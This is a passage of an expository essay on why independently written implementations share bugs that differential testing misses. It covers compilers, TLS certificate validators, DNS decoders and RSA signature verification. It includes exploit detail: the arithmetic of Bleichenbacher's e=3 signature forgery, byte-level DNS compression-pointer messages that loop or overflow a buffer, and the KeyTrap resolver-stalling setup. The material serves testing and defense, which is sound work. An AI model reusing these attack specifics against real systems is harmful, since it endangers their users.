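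Csmith's failure to find shared wrong answers is good evidence about optimisation bugs in ordinary integer code, but very little evidence about misreadings of the standard. The 2011 version didn't generate floating-point numbers, strings, unions, dynamic memory allocation, recursion or function pointers, although Yang describes a later method for handling unions. It also didn't test how well compilers conform to the standard in lesser-used features, such as functions that take a variable number of arguments. Regehr thought it entirely possible that compilers had correlated failures in such functions or in floating-point rounding.

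### When every compiler departs from the standard

A test generator can exclude a case that compilers appear to get wrong in the same way, such as `INT_MIN % -1`. With 32-bit integers, `INT_MIN` is −2,147,483,648. Dividing it by −1 leaves no remainder, so the answer should be 0. But the quotient, 2,147,483,648, is one too large for a 32-bit signed integer. On x86 processors, a single instruction calculates both the quotient and the remainder, and it raises an error if the quotient doesn't fit.

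Most compilers treated this remainder as undefined, although C99 doesn't explicitly say it is, so the Utah team had Csmith avoid the expression. This was sensible because the developers would probably have rejected bug reports about it, but Csmith therefore never tested a case where most compilers seemed to depart from C99's text. The next standard, C11, made the expression explicitly undefined.

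Regehr prefers to change the standard in such cases, which is practical because changing one sentence is easier than changing dozens of compilers and possibly slowing down existing programs. But if agreement among compilers always makes a behaviour correct, a shared bug is impossible by definition. A programmer who relied on C99's apparent meaning also still has a program that crashes, and under the new wording the crash is the programmer's fault.

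A better test is how developers respond when someone shows them the case. If they agree that the output is wrong and change the compiler, it was a bug, however many compilers shared it. Calling the behaviour a compiler bug achieves little when developers defend it and the committee accepts it, as with `INT_MIN % -1`.

### Volatile variables

By this test, compilers had many bugs in how they handled the C keyword `volatile`. It requires a compiler to carry out every read and write of a variable exactly as the program specifies, even if some look redundant. Programmers need it for code that interacts with hardware. For example, a watchdog timer restarts a device unless the software regularly resets the timer, and the reset may consist of reading a memory location and writing the same value back. If the compiler removes that step, the device will keep restarting.

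Eide and Regehr, in *Volatiles Are Miscompiled, and What to Do about It* (2008), tested 13 compilers and found that every one mishandled `volatile` in at least one program. Nine were versions of GCC, and a tenth combined LLVM with GCC's front end, so the sample was less varied than the number of compilers suggests. But the compilers from Intel, Sun and Freescale failed too. The paper also cites a 1995 study by a company that sold compiler tests, in which 11 of 12 commercial compilers failed at least one test of `volatile`.

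These results don't show how often compilers failed on the same program. For nine of the compilers, Eide and Regehr ran 250,000 random programs and counted the reads and writes of each volatile variable. They recorded an error if the counts differed between optimisation levels of the same compiler, but didn't check whether different compilers agreed. Error rates ranged from 0.04 per cent for one version of GCC to 18.7 per cent for the LLVM-based compiler.

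Matching errors are more likely here than with checksums because there are fewer plausible wrong answers. Two compilers that delete the watchdog reset will both perform no reads and no writes. Most compilers based on version 3 of GCC made this mistake, though they were closely related. Csmith's later tests don't settle whether compilers share such errors, because a missing read or write might not change the checksum.

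Eide and Regehr also describe two very similar bugs in GCC and LLVM. GCC moved the read of a volatile variable out of a loop, so the program read it once instead of on every iteration. LLVM kept a volatile variable's value in a register instead of reading it again. In each case the developers had forgotten to check whether the variable was volatile, and they fixed the bug by adding the check. But the mistakes were in different optimisations, so they would often have affected different programs.

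The paper suggests three reasons for such widespread errors: `volatile` conflicts with optimisation, its effects are hard to test, and the software that developers usually compile as a test rarely depends on it. These reasons apply to every compiler, so the same programs could be difficult for all of them even if the teams had no contact. Better testing greatly reduced the error rate of the LLVM-based compiler, which fell from 18.7 per cent to 0.002 per cent in its July 2008 development version after Eide and Regehr began reporting bugs.

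### A wrong answer from both GCC and LLVM

GCC and LLVM have given the same wrong output when a program converts a pointer to an integer and back. Lee, Hur and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling High-Level Optimizations and Low-Level Code in LLVM*, include a complete program that both compilers get wrong. This is its central part, with two variables renamed:

```c
int a = 0, y[1], x = 0;
uintptr_t addr = (uintptr_t)&x;
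uintptr_t end = (uintptr_t)(y + 1);
int n = addr != end;

if (n) { a = 100; addr = end; }
if (n) { a = 100; addr = (uintptr_t)y; }

*(int *)addr = 15;
printf("a=%d x=%d\n", a, x);
```

The program stores two addresses as integers. `addr` starts as the address of `x`, and `end` is the address just past the end of `y`. C lets a program calculate the address just past the end of an array, but not read or write through that pointer. `x` may be stored right after `y`, and `n` records whether the two addresses differ.

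If the addresses differ, both `if` statements run and `addr` becomes the address of `y`. The program then writes 15 into `y` and prints `a=100 x=0`. If the addresses are the same, neither `if` statement runs, so the program writes 15 into `x` and prints `a=0 x=15`. Lee and colleagues state that no other output is permitted. At `-O2`, GCC 7 and Clang 5 both produced a program that printed `a=0 x=0`.

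Ralf Jung, one of the paper's co-authors, explains this type of error with a shorter program in *Pointers Are Complicated II* (2020). Three optimisations each look reasonable but give a wrong result together. They apply to the program above as follows:

1. After the first `if` statement, `addr` always equals `end`, so the compiler replaces `addr` with `end`.
2. The program made `end` by converting the pointer `y + 1` to an integer. The compiler treats converting it back as simply giving `y + 1` again.
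3. The compiler now finds that 15 can be written only through a pointer derived from `y`. It treats such a pointer as unable to change `x`, so it prints the original value of `x`, which is 0.

The last step requires a pointer to have *provenance*, a record of which variable it came from, as well as an address. Removing the conversions in step 2 is valid only if integers have provenance too. But step 1 treats integers with equal values as interchangeable, which is valid only if they have no provenance. A compiler that does all three therefore relies on contradictory rules. Jung thinks compilers should stop removing the conversions.

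He reports that GCC's developers had made exactly the same mistake as LLVM's. He had also heard that Microsoft's and Intel's compilers had the problem, but didn't know how to verify this. GCC's own records support the comparison with LLVM. Biener (2017), in *PRE cannot blindly fold integer-to-pointer/pointer-to-integer round-trips*, discusses a GCC optimisation that removed the same kind of conversion.

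GCC's developers did not immediately agree that such behaviour was a bug. Krebbers (2015) reported in *Too strong optimizations int -> pointer casts* that a program printed 0 instead of 15. The same day, joseph (2015) argued in reply that the C committee clearly intended to allow optimisations based on where a pointer came from. But in October 2016 Biener (2016) confirmed the report and labelled it as wrong code. A related report, *== comparison on "one-past" pointer gives wrong result* (Sewell, 2014), was still open but suspended at its last update in February 2024.

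Developers of both compilers have treated the results as errors, but some people still defend the compilers. A reader of *What’s the difference between an integer and a pointer?*, a blog post that introduced the 2018 paper, argued that when a program converts a pointer to an integer and back, C requires only that the result compare equal to the original, not that it be usable for anything else. If so, the program by Lee and colleagues is undefined and any output is allowed, but the conversions would be almost useless.

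GCC and LLVM handle some such conversions differently. The same blog post describes a program that works out one variable's address from another's and writes 7 there. When the program calculated the distance between the two addresses, it printed 7 with both compilers. When the programmer hard-coded the distance from an earlier run, the program still printed 7 with Clang but printed the old value, 3, with GCC. Differential testing would flag this disagreement, but the C standard isn't detailed enough to determine which compiler is right.

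The shared error counts against the idea that compilers with different intermediate representations will have different bugs. Both compilers made the mistake while optimising, the stage where Yang and colleagues thought shared bugs were least likely. The two intermediate representations differ, but Lee and colleagues found that both had only informal rules for memory, so developers could adopt the same contradictory assumptions about pointers in each.

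Csmith could not have found this error because it generates only programs with one correct output. The program above has two, depending on where the compiler places `x` and `y`. Even a difference between optimisation levels would not prove there was a bug unless the tester knew that `a=0 x=0` was impossible. Researchers discovered Jung's example while writing a mathematically precise specification of LLVM, which required them to decide whether an integer keeps information about the pointer it came from.

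## What can TLS certificate validators get wrong together?

Separately written certificate validators have left out the same security check. Four small libraries released between 2011 and 2013 accepted certificates that their issuers had not authorised for identifying a server. A tester who compared only those four would have missed the omission because they agreed. Researchers found it because they also tested stricter libraries and analysed the code.

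Joint failures are harder to detect here than in compilers, because a validator gives only a yes-or-no verdict and any two wrong verdicts match.

### What a validator checks

Transport Layer Security (TLS) protects connections between browsers and websites. When a browser connects, the site's server sends an X.509 *certificate*, a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Validating this certificate is the browser's only protection against an attacker who impersonates the site.

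A *certificate authority* (CA) signs the site's certificate. A second CA may have signed the first one's certificate, and so on up to a *root* certificate that the browser already trusts. The validator follows this chain of trust and checks each certificate's signature and dates.

A validator must also enforce limits on what each certificate allows. Every CA's certificate needs a setting called the *CA bit*. Without this rule, the owner of any website could issue certificates for other sites. A *path length* limits how many further CAs may follow in the chain, and if it is zero, the next certificate must be the last. *Key usage* settings state what a key is for, such as signing software or identifying a server. Certificates carry these limits in optional fields called *extensions*. If an issuer marks an extension as *critical*, a validator that doesn't recognise it must reject the certificate.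 Most of these rules come from RFC 5280, the Internet standard for certificates.

### Certificates made from spare parts

*Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2014) described the first large-scale automated test of certificate validation code. Brubaker, Jana and colleagues collected 243,246 certificates by scanning the Internet and built new ones from their parts.

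The certificate generator filled most fields by copying each value from a randomly chosen certificate. It added up to ten extensions, giving rare values the same chance as common ones, and occasionally switched an extension between critical and non-critical. It filled in the issuer's name and signature correctly, because otherwise every library would have rejected the certificate before reaching the other checks. The resulting "frankencerts" were readable as certificates but contained combinations of values that no real CA would issue.

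The researchers ran 8,127,600 frankencerts through eight open-source libraries, and 62,022 caused disagreements. Grouping these by the exact combination of error codes gave 208 kinds of discrepancy. The researchers traced these to 15 root causes by reading the source code of the libraries that disagreed, rather than by taking a vote.

One cause involved version 1 certificates, an old format that has no extensions and therefore no CA bit. A validator must reject a version 1 CA certificate unless it can confirm by some other means that the holder is a CA. MatrixSSL and GnuTLS both wrongly accepted such certificates, because of different programming mistakes. MatrixSSL skipped the CA check for any certificate older than version 3. GnuTLS's developers intended to accept version 1 certificates only as roots, but one function changed one setting while another tested a different one, so GnuTLS accepted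 them anywhere in the chain. If an application trusted the CA that had issued a site's version 1 certificate, the site's owner could issue fake certificates for any other site.

Several other checks were missing from three or four libraries at once:

| Rule that the libraries failed to enforce | Libraries that accepted the bad certificate |
|---|---|
| Version 1 certificates must not act as intermediate CAs | GnuTLS, MatrixSSL |
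| A CA may certify only the sites that its own certificate permits | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |
| Validators must reject unknown critical extensions | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |
| The server's key must be authorised for TLS connections | PolarSSL, GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |
| The certificate must be authorised for identifying a server | PolarSSL, GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |

The other four libraries, OpenSSL, NSS, OpenJDK and Bouncy Castle, enforced all of these rules.

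A library that doesn't check a rule accepts every certificate whose only defect is breaking that rule. For the last two rules, the overlap ratio *r* between any two of the four faulty libraries is therefore 1, so comparing them never reveals the fault. If a tester had picked three of the eight libraries at random, all three would be wrong in 4 of the 56 possible groups, and the tester would see agreement. In another 24, two would be wrong, and a majority vote would identify the correct library as the faulty one. Comparing three of the missile programs would have worked much better.

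GnuTLS once checked key usage, but its developers removed the check after people whose certificates had incorrect settings filed bug reports. Several other libraries accepted those certificates, so GnuTLS had to accept them too to remain compatible. When only one library enforces a rule, it looks broken to its users, which puts pressure on its developers to drop the check. Each time they do, differential testing has one fewer library whose results could reveal that the others omit it.

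Brubaker and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake made by every implementation would not produce a discrepancy. In a borderline example from their results, all eight libraries accepted 512-bit RSA keys, and only Opera, of the four browsers in the same test, warned that such a key was weak. The researchers list this separately from the validation errors, and accepting a short key is arguably a policy choice, but comparing only the libraries would not have flagged it. The majority behavior was also unsafe for certificates signed with MD5, a hash function that attackers already knew how to exploit, which six libraries accepted and two rejected.

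### Thirty patterns out of 32

If five validators each accept or reject a certificate, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of verdicts. In 30 of them, at least two validators disagree, so the tester sees a discrepancy. The other two are unanimous acceptance and unanimous rejection, which show no discrepancy even if the verdict is wrong. With *n* validators, 2ⁿ − 2 patterns show a discrepancy. Chen and Su make the same calculation for nine validators in *Guided Differential Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* and get 510.

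When all five validators accept an invalid certificate, the result is the same unanimous acceptance that a valid certificate rightly gets. When all five reject a valid certificate, the result is the same unanimous rejection that an invalid one should get.

Unanimous rejection can also hide a missing check. Suppose a certificate has expired and its key usage also does not allow it to identify a server. Every validator will reject it because of the date, even if none of them checks key usage.

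Something like this probably misled Brubaker and colleagues, who reported that PolarSSL and CyaSSL were too strict about path length because both rejected a type of chain that RFC 5280 allows. In *SymCerts* (2017), Chau, Chowdhury and colleagues analysed the same versions and found that neither library checked the path length of intermediate CAs at all. They suspect that the libraries rejected the chains because of other errors in the frankencerts.

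Comparing the reasons for rejection helps, just as comparing all 241 values would have helped with the missile programs. But many libraries return only a generic error, and most return only one error even if a certificate has several defects. Brubaker and colleagues could compare reasons in detail only for the browsers and four of the libraries.

### Filling the visible patterns

Most later work on certificate testing has tried to generate better certificates. Chen and Su's tool, mucert, starts with 1,006 real certificates and changes them one at a time. It keeps every change that makes OpenSSL execute at least as much of its code on the whole set as before, and a few that make it execute less. Chen and Su reduce the 208 kinds of discrepancy from 2014 to nine by counting only whether validators accept or reject a certificate. Mucert's best set of 1,006 certificates produced 28 kinds.

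Nie, Wan and colleagues, in *Coverage-directed Differential Testing of X.509 Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, followed in 2023 with Transcert, which also uses code coverage to choose which certificates to change. Paracha, Posluns and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinating Certificates*, then introduced MLCerts. It uses language models to write certificates, because X.509 certificates have a readable text form and a model's plausible nonsense makes good test input. They compared the three approaches on five libraries:

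| Method | Visible patterns produced, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Frankencerts | 2 |
| Transcert | 20 |
| MLCerts | 26 |

This is a large improvement, but it leaves only four patterns of disagreement for any future generator to find. Even a generator that found all 30 would reveal nothing about the two patterns in which every validator agrees. It might well produce certificates that trigger a shared bug, but the comparison would discard them because every validator gives the same result.

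Guiding a generator by code coverage has a related weakness. It favors certificates that reach new code in the reference library, so it doesn't steer the generator toward certificates that would expose a missing check, because the library has no code for that check.

Testers could look for shared bugs by reading the certificates that every validator accepts. In Chen and Su's experiments these were very rare. The 1,006 certificates in mucert's best set caused 252 disagreements, 753 unanimous rejections and one unanimous acceptance. None of the 100,000 frankencerts passed all nine validators. A person could check so few by hand, but they are rare because random changes usually leave a certificate with several defects, and at least one validator rejects it for one of them. To expose a check that all the validators lack, testers need certificates that are valid except for one broken rule.

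Chen and Su found leniency that several of the nine validators shared, but they don't discuss errors common to all nine. If the first certificate in a chain was a trusted, self-signed CA certificate, OpenSSL, PolarSSL and GnuTLS accepted the chain without checking the rest. The developers defended this departure from the standard, saying that many misinformed users include the root certificate in the chains they provide, and that accepting such chains also lets people choose to trust a self-signed certificate.

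### How many separate implementations?

Validators in a comparison can share code, so counting them can overstate how many are independent. When Brubaker and colleagues tested browsers as well as libraries, Firefox and Chrome both used versions of NSS, and WebKit had a version based on GnuTLS. Adding these browsers to a vote would have counted some of the same code twice.

Chrome on Linux shared a dangerous flaw with NSS. If a certificate had expired and came from an untrusted issuer, NSS reported only that it had expired. Users often ignore that warning because it usually means that an administrator forgot to renew a certificate. An attacker could therefore use an expired fake certificate, and users would see only a warning that looked harmless. Firefox reported both problems because, according to NSS's developers, Mozilla's products use an extra layer of code that can request a full list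 of errors. Programs that share code can still behave differently, but a tester shouldn't count them as fully independent.

The five libraries in the MLCerts study include OpenSSL and LibreSSL, which began in 2014 as a copy of OpenSSL's code. The shared origin was still visible several years later. In *Analyzing Semantic Correctness of Security-critical Algorithm Implementations with Symbolic Execution*, Chau counted the possible routes through the signature-checking code of various programs. In one test, OpenSSL and LibreSSL each had 4,008 routes, while GnuTLS had 570 and mbed TLS had 51,276.

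The MLCerts result shows that OpenSSL and LibreSSL now differ in some ways. If they always agreed, the five libraries would behave like four, and only 2⁴ − 2 = 14 patterns of disagreement could appear. MLCerts produced 26, so OpenSSL and LibreSSL must disagree in at least 12 of them. But a single certificate is enough to produce a pattern, so the two libraries could disagree on just 16 certificates in a million and all 30 patterns could still appear. The number of patterns therefore doesn't measure how often the two libraries agree, or how many bugs LibreSSL inherited.

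Chau and colleagues make the family relationships explicit. Their nine implementations come from only four families:

- axTLS, in two versions
- MatrixSSL, in two versions
- CyaSSL and its successor, wolfSSL
- PolarSSL, its successor mbed TLS, and tropicSSL, a separate project that started from PolarSSL's code

The researchers were not surprised that tropicSSL, an old copy of PolarSSL, accepted certificates before their start dates, as PolarSSL did. But comparing an old copy with a newer version of the original can also reveal bugs. TropicSSL treated a path length of zero as no limit because its code was missing an asterisk, a mistake that later versions of PolarSSL had corrected.

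### Searching for checks that are missing

SymCerts can find a missing check without comparing libraries. It uses *symbolic execution*, which runs a program with some of its input left unknown. At each branch, a solver works out which directions are possible for some input, and the tool follows each of them. Every route ends in acceptance or rejection, and a formula describes the certificates that would take it. Together, these formulas approximate the set of certificates that a library accepts and the set it rejects.

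Chau and colleagues fixed each certificate's structure and left only selected values unknown, because leaving a whole certificate unknown would create too many routes through the code. They also replaced the cryptographic functions with simple stand-ins and usually limited the chain to three certificates.

The first way to use the formulas is to search their text. If the path length appears in none of a library's formulas, the library makes no decision that depends on it. The researchers found this in CyaSSL and wolfSSL, while PolarSSL and tropicSSL used the path length only on the root certificate. MatrixSSL, CyaSSL and both versions of axTLS accepted unknown critical extensions.

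Key usage best illustrates what this adds. CyaSSL 2.7.0, MatrixSSL 3.4.2 and axTLS 1.4.3 ignored it, and axTLS recognised none of the standard extensions in the study. PolarSSL 1.2.8 read the key usage settings but didn't act on them. These are the four libraries from the start of this section, one from each family, and they would all have given the same wrong verdict on a certificate whose only defect was its key usage. The search would have flagged the first three even if no other library existed. It missed PolarSSL because PolarSSL checked the settings' format, so they appeared in its formulas.

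Chau and colleagues had to compare libraries to find checks that exist but are wrong. They used a solver to find a certificate that satisfied one of the first library's acceptance formulas and one of the second's rejection formulas. Unlike random testing, this can find a disagreement that depends on a single unusual value.

One of the bugs it exposed was in two libraries from separate families, wolfSSL 3.6.6 and MatrixSSL 3.7.2. Each permitted purpose of a key has a numerical identifier. Both libraries added up the identifier's bytes and compared only the total, rather than the whole identifier. The identifier for server authentication adds up to 71, so both would also accept any other purpose whose bytes added up to 71. An attacker could ask a CA for a certificate with a harmless-looking custom purpose that had the same total, and use it to impersonate a server. Comparing only these two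 libraries would not have revealed the bug. The text search would have missed it too, because both libraries did use the identifier.

Three families also misread dates. One certificate date format has a two-digit year, and under RFC 5280, 00 to 49 mean 2000 to 2049 while 50 to 99 mean 1950 to 1999. The code that Chau and colleagues reproduce gives these results:

| Two-digit year | Correct century | MatrixSSL 3.7.2 | tropicSSL | axTLS |
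|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00–49 | 2000s | 2000s | 2000s | 2000s |
| 50 | 1900s | 2000s | 2000s | 2000s |
| 51–89 | 1900s | 2000s | 2000s | 1900s |
| 90–95 | 1900s | 2000s | 1900s | 1900s |
| 96–99 | 1900s | 1900s | 1900s | 1900s |

A tester who compared only axTLS, MatrixSSL and tropicSSL would correctly blame MatrixSSL for the years 90 to 95. For 51 to 89, a majority vote would wrongly blame axTLS. For the year 50, all three make the same mistake, so the tester would see no disagreement. That happens for only one year in a hundred, so the tester would still have plenty of chances to notice a problem in the date code. But fixing MatrixSSL and tropicSSL to match axTLS would leave all three wrong about the year 50.

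The researchers list several limitations, including unexamined hostname checks and simplified text fields, but they don't discuss errors common to every library. Ideally, they would have compared each library with the exact sets of certificates that the standard accepts and rejects, but no formal version of the standard existed, so they compared the libraries with each other. They suggest that a formally verified validator could one day serve as the reference.

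### Taking the verdict from the standard

RFCcert, another testing method, gets its expected verdicts from the text of the standard. It extracts rules from the relevant documents and builds certificates that each follow or break one rule. A patent for the method, *RFC-directed differential testing method of certificate validation in SSL/TLS implementations*, counts a bug whenever a library's verdict differs from the expected one, and scores each library by the percentage of its verdicts that match. Since this doesn't require two libraries to disagree, RFCcert can detect a mistake that all of them make.

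RFCcert can find bugs that validators share only when it correctly extracts the rules they break. Nie and colleagues point out that it looks for words such as "must" and "should", so it may miss rules that don't contain them. It may also misclassify a rule or fail to connect parts of a rule that appear in different places. Its 89 certificates each target a single rule, so they don't test combinations of rules.

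Nie and colleagues extracted 459 rules from RFC 5280 to see how many Transcert and RFCcert could test. Transcert's certificates tested 120, including 85 that RFCcert's did not. Of the 339 that Transcert missed, 165 needed fields or values that its starting certificates lacked. For example, none of those certificates limited which sites a CA could certify, so Transcert tested none of the rules about such limits. Transcert could not test another 54 because it builds certificates with PyOpenSSL, which could not make the necessary changes.

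Even when Transcert tests a rule, it reports a difference only if some libraries accept the certificate and others reject it. For example, RFC 5280 forbids a certificate to contain the same extension twice, but OpenSSL, GnuTLS, MatrixSSL and NSS all accepted such certificates, and only mbed TLS rejected them. Transcert and RFCcert both revealed this difference, though a majority vote would have wrongly marked mbed TLS as faulty. The mbed TLS developers had begun to forbid repeated extensions after Chen and Su reported the issue. Without that change, all five libraries might have accepted the certificates, and Transcert would then have reported no difference.

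A standard can be unclear about what a validator should do. Nie and colleagues found that RFC 5280 ambiguously describes the main goal of chain validation as confirming that a key belongs to "a subject distinguished name or a subject alternative name", two ways to identify the certificate's owner. They warned that libraries may accept certificates that contain neither. When they reported the problem to the responsible group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the standard, the group agreed that inconsistent terms and careless use of "or" and "and/or" had caused misunderstandings, and proposed replacing the two kinds of name with "subject identifier(s)". Anyone who derives expected verdicts from an ambiguous sentence may misread it in the same way as the libraries' developers, in which case the test won't catch the mistake.

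## How does a specification lead separate teams to the same mistake?

Teams that share no code still work from the same specification, and a flaw in it can lead them all to the same wrong output. The specification may be ambiguous, omit a necessary check, or require something harmful. If every team responds to the flaw in the same way, their programs' outputs match and differential testing misses the bug.

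A *conformance test*, which takes its expected outputs from the specification as RFCcert does, can catch some of these bugs:

| Flaw in the text | What the teams do | Can a conformance test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity: a rule has two plausible meanings | Most choose the wrong one | Yes, if the test's author chooses the right one |
| Omission: the text defines a valid input but doesn't mention a check needed to reject some invalid ones | Most leave out the check | Yes, if the test includes one of those inputs |
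| Harmful requirement: following a rule causes damage | All follow it | No, because the harmful behaviour is what the test requires |

An ambiguous rule hides a bug only if most teams interpret it the same way. Suppose a share *w* of implementations get the rule wrong and all give the same wrong output. A comparison of three random implementations then shows a discrepancy with probability 1 − *w*³ − (1 − *w*)³. This probability is 75 per cent if *w* is 0.5, but only 27 per cent if *w* is 0.9, because all three are then wrong 73 per cent of the time. If the specification itself requires the harmful behaviour, every implementation that follows it behaves the same way, and a discrepancy appears only if some team departs from the specification.

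A loose specification can even help differential testing. The standards for HTTP/1.1, a protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate, set a strict grammar for senders but mostly let receivers interpret malformed messages as they like. *The HTTP Garden* (Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly every pair of implementations therefore interprets some messages differently. The team found more than 100 bugs by comparing servers.

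### Ambiguity: a pointer to an earlier name

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as `example.com` into the numerical addresses of computers. A DNS message stores a name as a series of labels, with a length byte before each label and a zero byte at the end. To save space, a sender can replace all or the last part of a name with a two-byte *compression pointer* to an earlier copy of the same text. The pointer's first two bits are ones, and the other 14 give a position in bytes from the start of the message.

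In *Common Implementation Anti-Patterns* (RFC 9267), Dashevskyi, dos Santos and colleagues (2022) describe mistakes they found in the DNS code of several network stacks, the software that handles a device's Internet traffic. They include a simplified faulty decoder that copies each label into a buffer, jumps whenever it reaches a pointer, and stops only at a zero byte.

An attacker can make this decoder run forever. The message header occupies bytes 0 to 11, so the first name starts at byte 12. The attacker puts a pointer there, the hexadecimal bytes `C0 0C`. Without its first two bits, this value is 12, so the decoder jumps to byte 12, finds the same pointer and jumps again.

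In a second, more damaging message, bytes 12 to 16 hold the length and text of the label `test`, and bytes 17 and 18 hold a pointer to byte 12. The decoder copies `test`, jumps back to byte 12 and copies it again. Since the buffer holds 255 bytes, the 64th copy runs past the end and starts to overwrite other memory, which may let an attacker run code on the device.

The original DNS standard, RFC 1035 (1987), describes a pointer as leading to a "prior" occurrence of the same name, but contains no explicit warning against following pointers without checking them. "Prior" could mean earlier than the pointer or earlier than the name that contains it. In the `test` message, byte 12 is "prior" only in the first sense, because it comes before the pointer at byte 17 but is the start of the name that the decoder is reading.

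RFC 9267 shows how easy it is to choose the weaker meaning. It recommends checking that a pointer's target comes before the pointer, and states that loops can then never occur. But its own `test` example passes this check and still loops. Its other recommendations would stop the loop, because they limit a name to 255 bytes and forbid following the same pointer twice. Every team that adopted only the first check would have the same bug. A safer check requires each jump to land before the start of the stretch of text that the decoder has just read. The jump targets then keep decreasing, so the decoder must eventually stop.

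Separate teams can make the same mistake even when the specification is clear. RFC 1035 states that the first two bits of a DNS compression pointer are both ones, but the uIP and picoTCP stacks each accepted pointers with only one of those bits set.

Dashevskyi and colleagues take their examples from seven stacks:

| Missing check | Stacks named as examples |
|---|---|
| Where a pointer leads | uIP, picoTCP, NicheStack |
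| Length of labels and names | Nut/OS, Nucleus NET |
| Position of the final zero byte | uIP, FNET, Nut/OS, Nucleus NET |
| Length of a record's data | Contiki, Nut/OS, Nucleus NET |
| Number of records in the message | uIP, picoTCP, Nut/OS, Nucleus NET |

These are examples, not full counts, but the researchers also saw several implementations that limited how often a decoder could follow a pointer. Comparing one of those with the faulty decoder would have exposed the loop, though a tester wouldn't need the comparison because the faulty decoder would hang. The hard part is thinking to send a message that triggers the loop. Warnings alone did little to help. A draft standard pointed out the danger in 1999, and a vulnerability report on network analysis tools followed in 2000, yet one such tool, Wireshark, still had an infinite loop in its DNS code in 2017.

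### Omission: data after the end of a signature

Many separately written cryptographic libraries once accepted forged RSA signatures because they didn't check for extra data. To sign a message with RSA, the signer calculates a *hash* (a short fingerprint of the message), puts it in a padded block of bytes, and uses a private key to turn the block into a signature. The verifier recovers the block by raising the signature to a public power *e* and taking the remainder after division by a large public number. Some keys use *e* = 3 because it makes verification fast.

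Under the standard PKCS #1 v1.5, the block has this layout:

```
00 01 FF FF ... FF 00 [hash type] [hash]
```

The `FF` bytes fill the spare space, so the hash ends exactly where the block ends. But some verifiers read the block from the left, skipped the padding, read the hash and stopped. They therefore also accepted this:

```
00 01 FF FF ... FF 00 [hash type] [hash] [anything]
```

In a conference talk in August 2006, the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that this mistake lets an attacker forge signatures without the private key. *Bleichenbacher's RSA signature forgery based on implementation error* (Finney, 2006) describes the method. If *e* is 3, the attacker needs a number whose cube starts with the right bytes. The cube is smaller than the public number, so taking the remainder doesn't change it.

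Bleichenbacher's example used a 3072-bit key and left 2,072 bits free after the hash. Let *D* be the 288-bit number formed by the last `00` of the padding, the hash type and the hash, and let *K* = 2²⁸⁸ − *D*. With zeros in the free space, the block equals 2³⁰⁵⁷ − *K* × 2²⁰⁷². The attacker adjusts the message until *K* is divisible by 3, then submits the signature

*s* = 2¹⁰¹⁹ − *K* × 2³⁴ / 3.

Its cube is

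*s*³ = 2³⁰⁵⁷ − *K* × 2²⁰⁷² + *K*² × 2¹⁰⁸⁷ / 3 − *K*³ × 2¹⁰² / 27.

The first two terms are the block the attacker wants. The other two add up to less than 2¹⁶⁶³, so they affect only the free space, which the faulty verifier ignores.

Certificate authorities usually had shorter keys, which leave an attacker fewer free bits. Kühn, Pyshkin and colleagues extended the attack to 1024-bit keys in *Variants of Bleichenbacher's Low-Exponent Attack on PKCS#1 RSA Signatures*. These keys leave only 656 free bits, while neighbouring cubes can be almost 2⁶⁷³ apart, so an attempt succeeds about once in 2¹⁷ (131,072) tries. After each failure, the attacker can change the fake certificate's expiry date by one second and try again. Finding a forgery this way took two or three minutes on a laptop, and several browsers trusted authorities whose keys had *e* = 3.

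*PKCS #1* version 2.1 (Jonsson and Kaliski, 2003) includes a safe method, in which the verifier builds the expected block from the message and compares it with the recovered one. Any extra data would make the two differ. But a note adds that a verifier could save memory by decoding the recovered block instead, using an operation "not specified in this document". The note doesn't list what a decoder must check. Another note suggests that a cautious implementer might keep the decoding method from version 1.5 to avoid rejecting some older signatures. According to Kühn and colleagues, the major implementations all decoded the block.

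CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, listed 35 vendors as affected and seven as unaffected. Many of those vendors distributed the same libraries, so the number of separate mistakes was much smaller. OpenSSL, Mozilla's NSS and two Java libraries, Bouncy Castle and one from a group called IAIK, all needed fixes. RSA Security, whose research laboratory had published the standard, also had to update one of its products.

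At least two implementations rejected the extra data. The developers of PuTTY, a program for connecting to remote computers, replied that their code required the hash to be at the end of the block. GnuTLS was on CERT/CC's affected list, but Kühn and colleagues found that it returned an error if anything followed the hash. Its bug, which OpenSSL shared, was that it ignored a field inside the hash type, where an attacker could also hide arbitrary data.

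A tester comparing OpenSSL, NSS and Bouncy Castle on a block with trailing data would have found no discrepancy. Adding GnuTLS would have produced one, but a majority vote would have wrongly marked GnuTLS as the faulty implementation. OpenSSL and GnuTLS would have agreed on a block with data hidden in the ignored field.

Random testing would probably not have reached either mistake. A random signature produces a random block, and the chance that this block begins with the ten bytes the standard requires is about 1 in 2⁸⁰. A careful verifier rejects any other block before reaching the hash. To get past this check, a tester can generate a private key and use it to sign deliberately malformed blocks.

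The same kind of mistake kept coming back. In September 2006, Finney pointed out in *Why the exponent 3 error happened* that the repaired version of Firefox still checked padding badly. One function accepted a block with no `FF` bytes, which gave an attacker almost the whole block to fill. Ten years after the original talk, Valsorda read the source code of a popular Python library and reported a similar flaw in *Bleichenbacher'06 signature forgery in python-rsa*. Chau then used symbolic execution on 15 implementations and found exploitable flaws in three: Openswan, strongSwan and axTLS. Some tools that generate keys for Openswan and strongSwan, which secure network connections, still forced *e* to be 3.

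### Harmful requirement: trying every key

DNSSEC, an extension of DNS, lets a domain's owner sign its records. *Resolvers*, the servers that look up names for users, can then check that nobody has altered an answer. Each signature includes a *key tag*, a 16-bit number that helps the resolver find the right key, but several keys can have the same tag. RFC 4035 requires the resolver to try each matching key until one works. RFC 6840 also recommends trying every signature. These rules keep a domain reachable if some of its keys or signatures are wrong.

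In *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail*, Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can exploit these rules to stall a resolver with a single response, an attack they named KeyTrap. The attacker sets up a domain with many keys that share a tag and many invalid signatures that refer to that tag, then gets a resolver to look up a name there. The researchers' version had 582 keys and 340 signatures, so a resolver had to make 582 × 340 = 197,880 checks before giving up.

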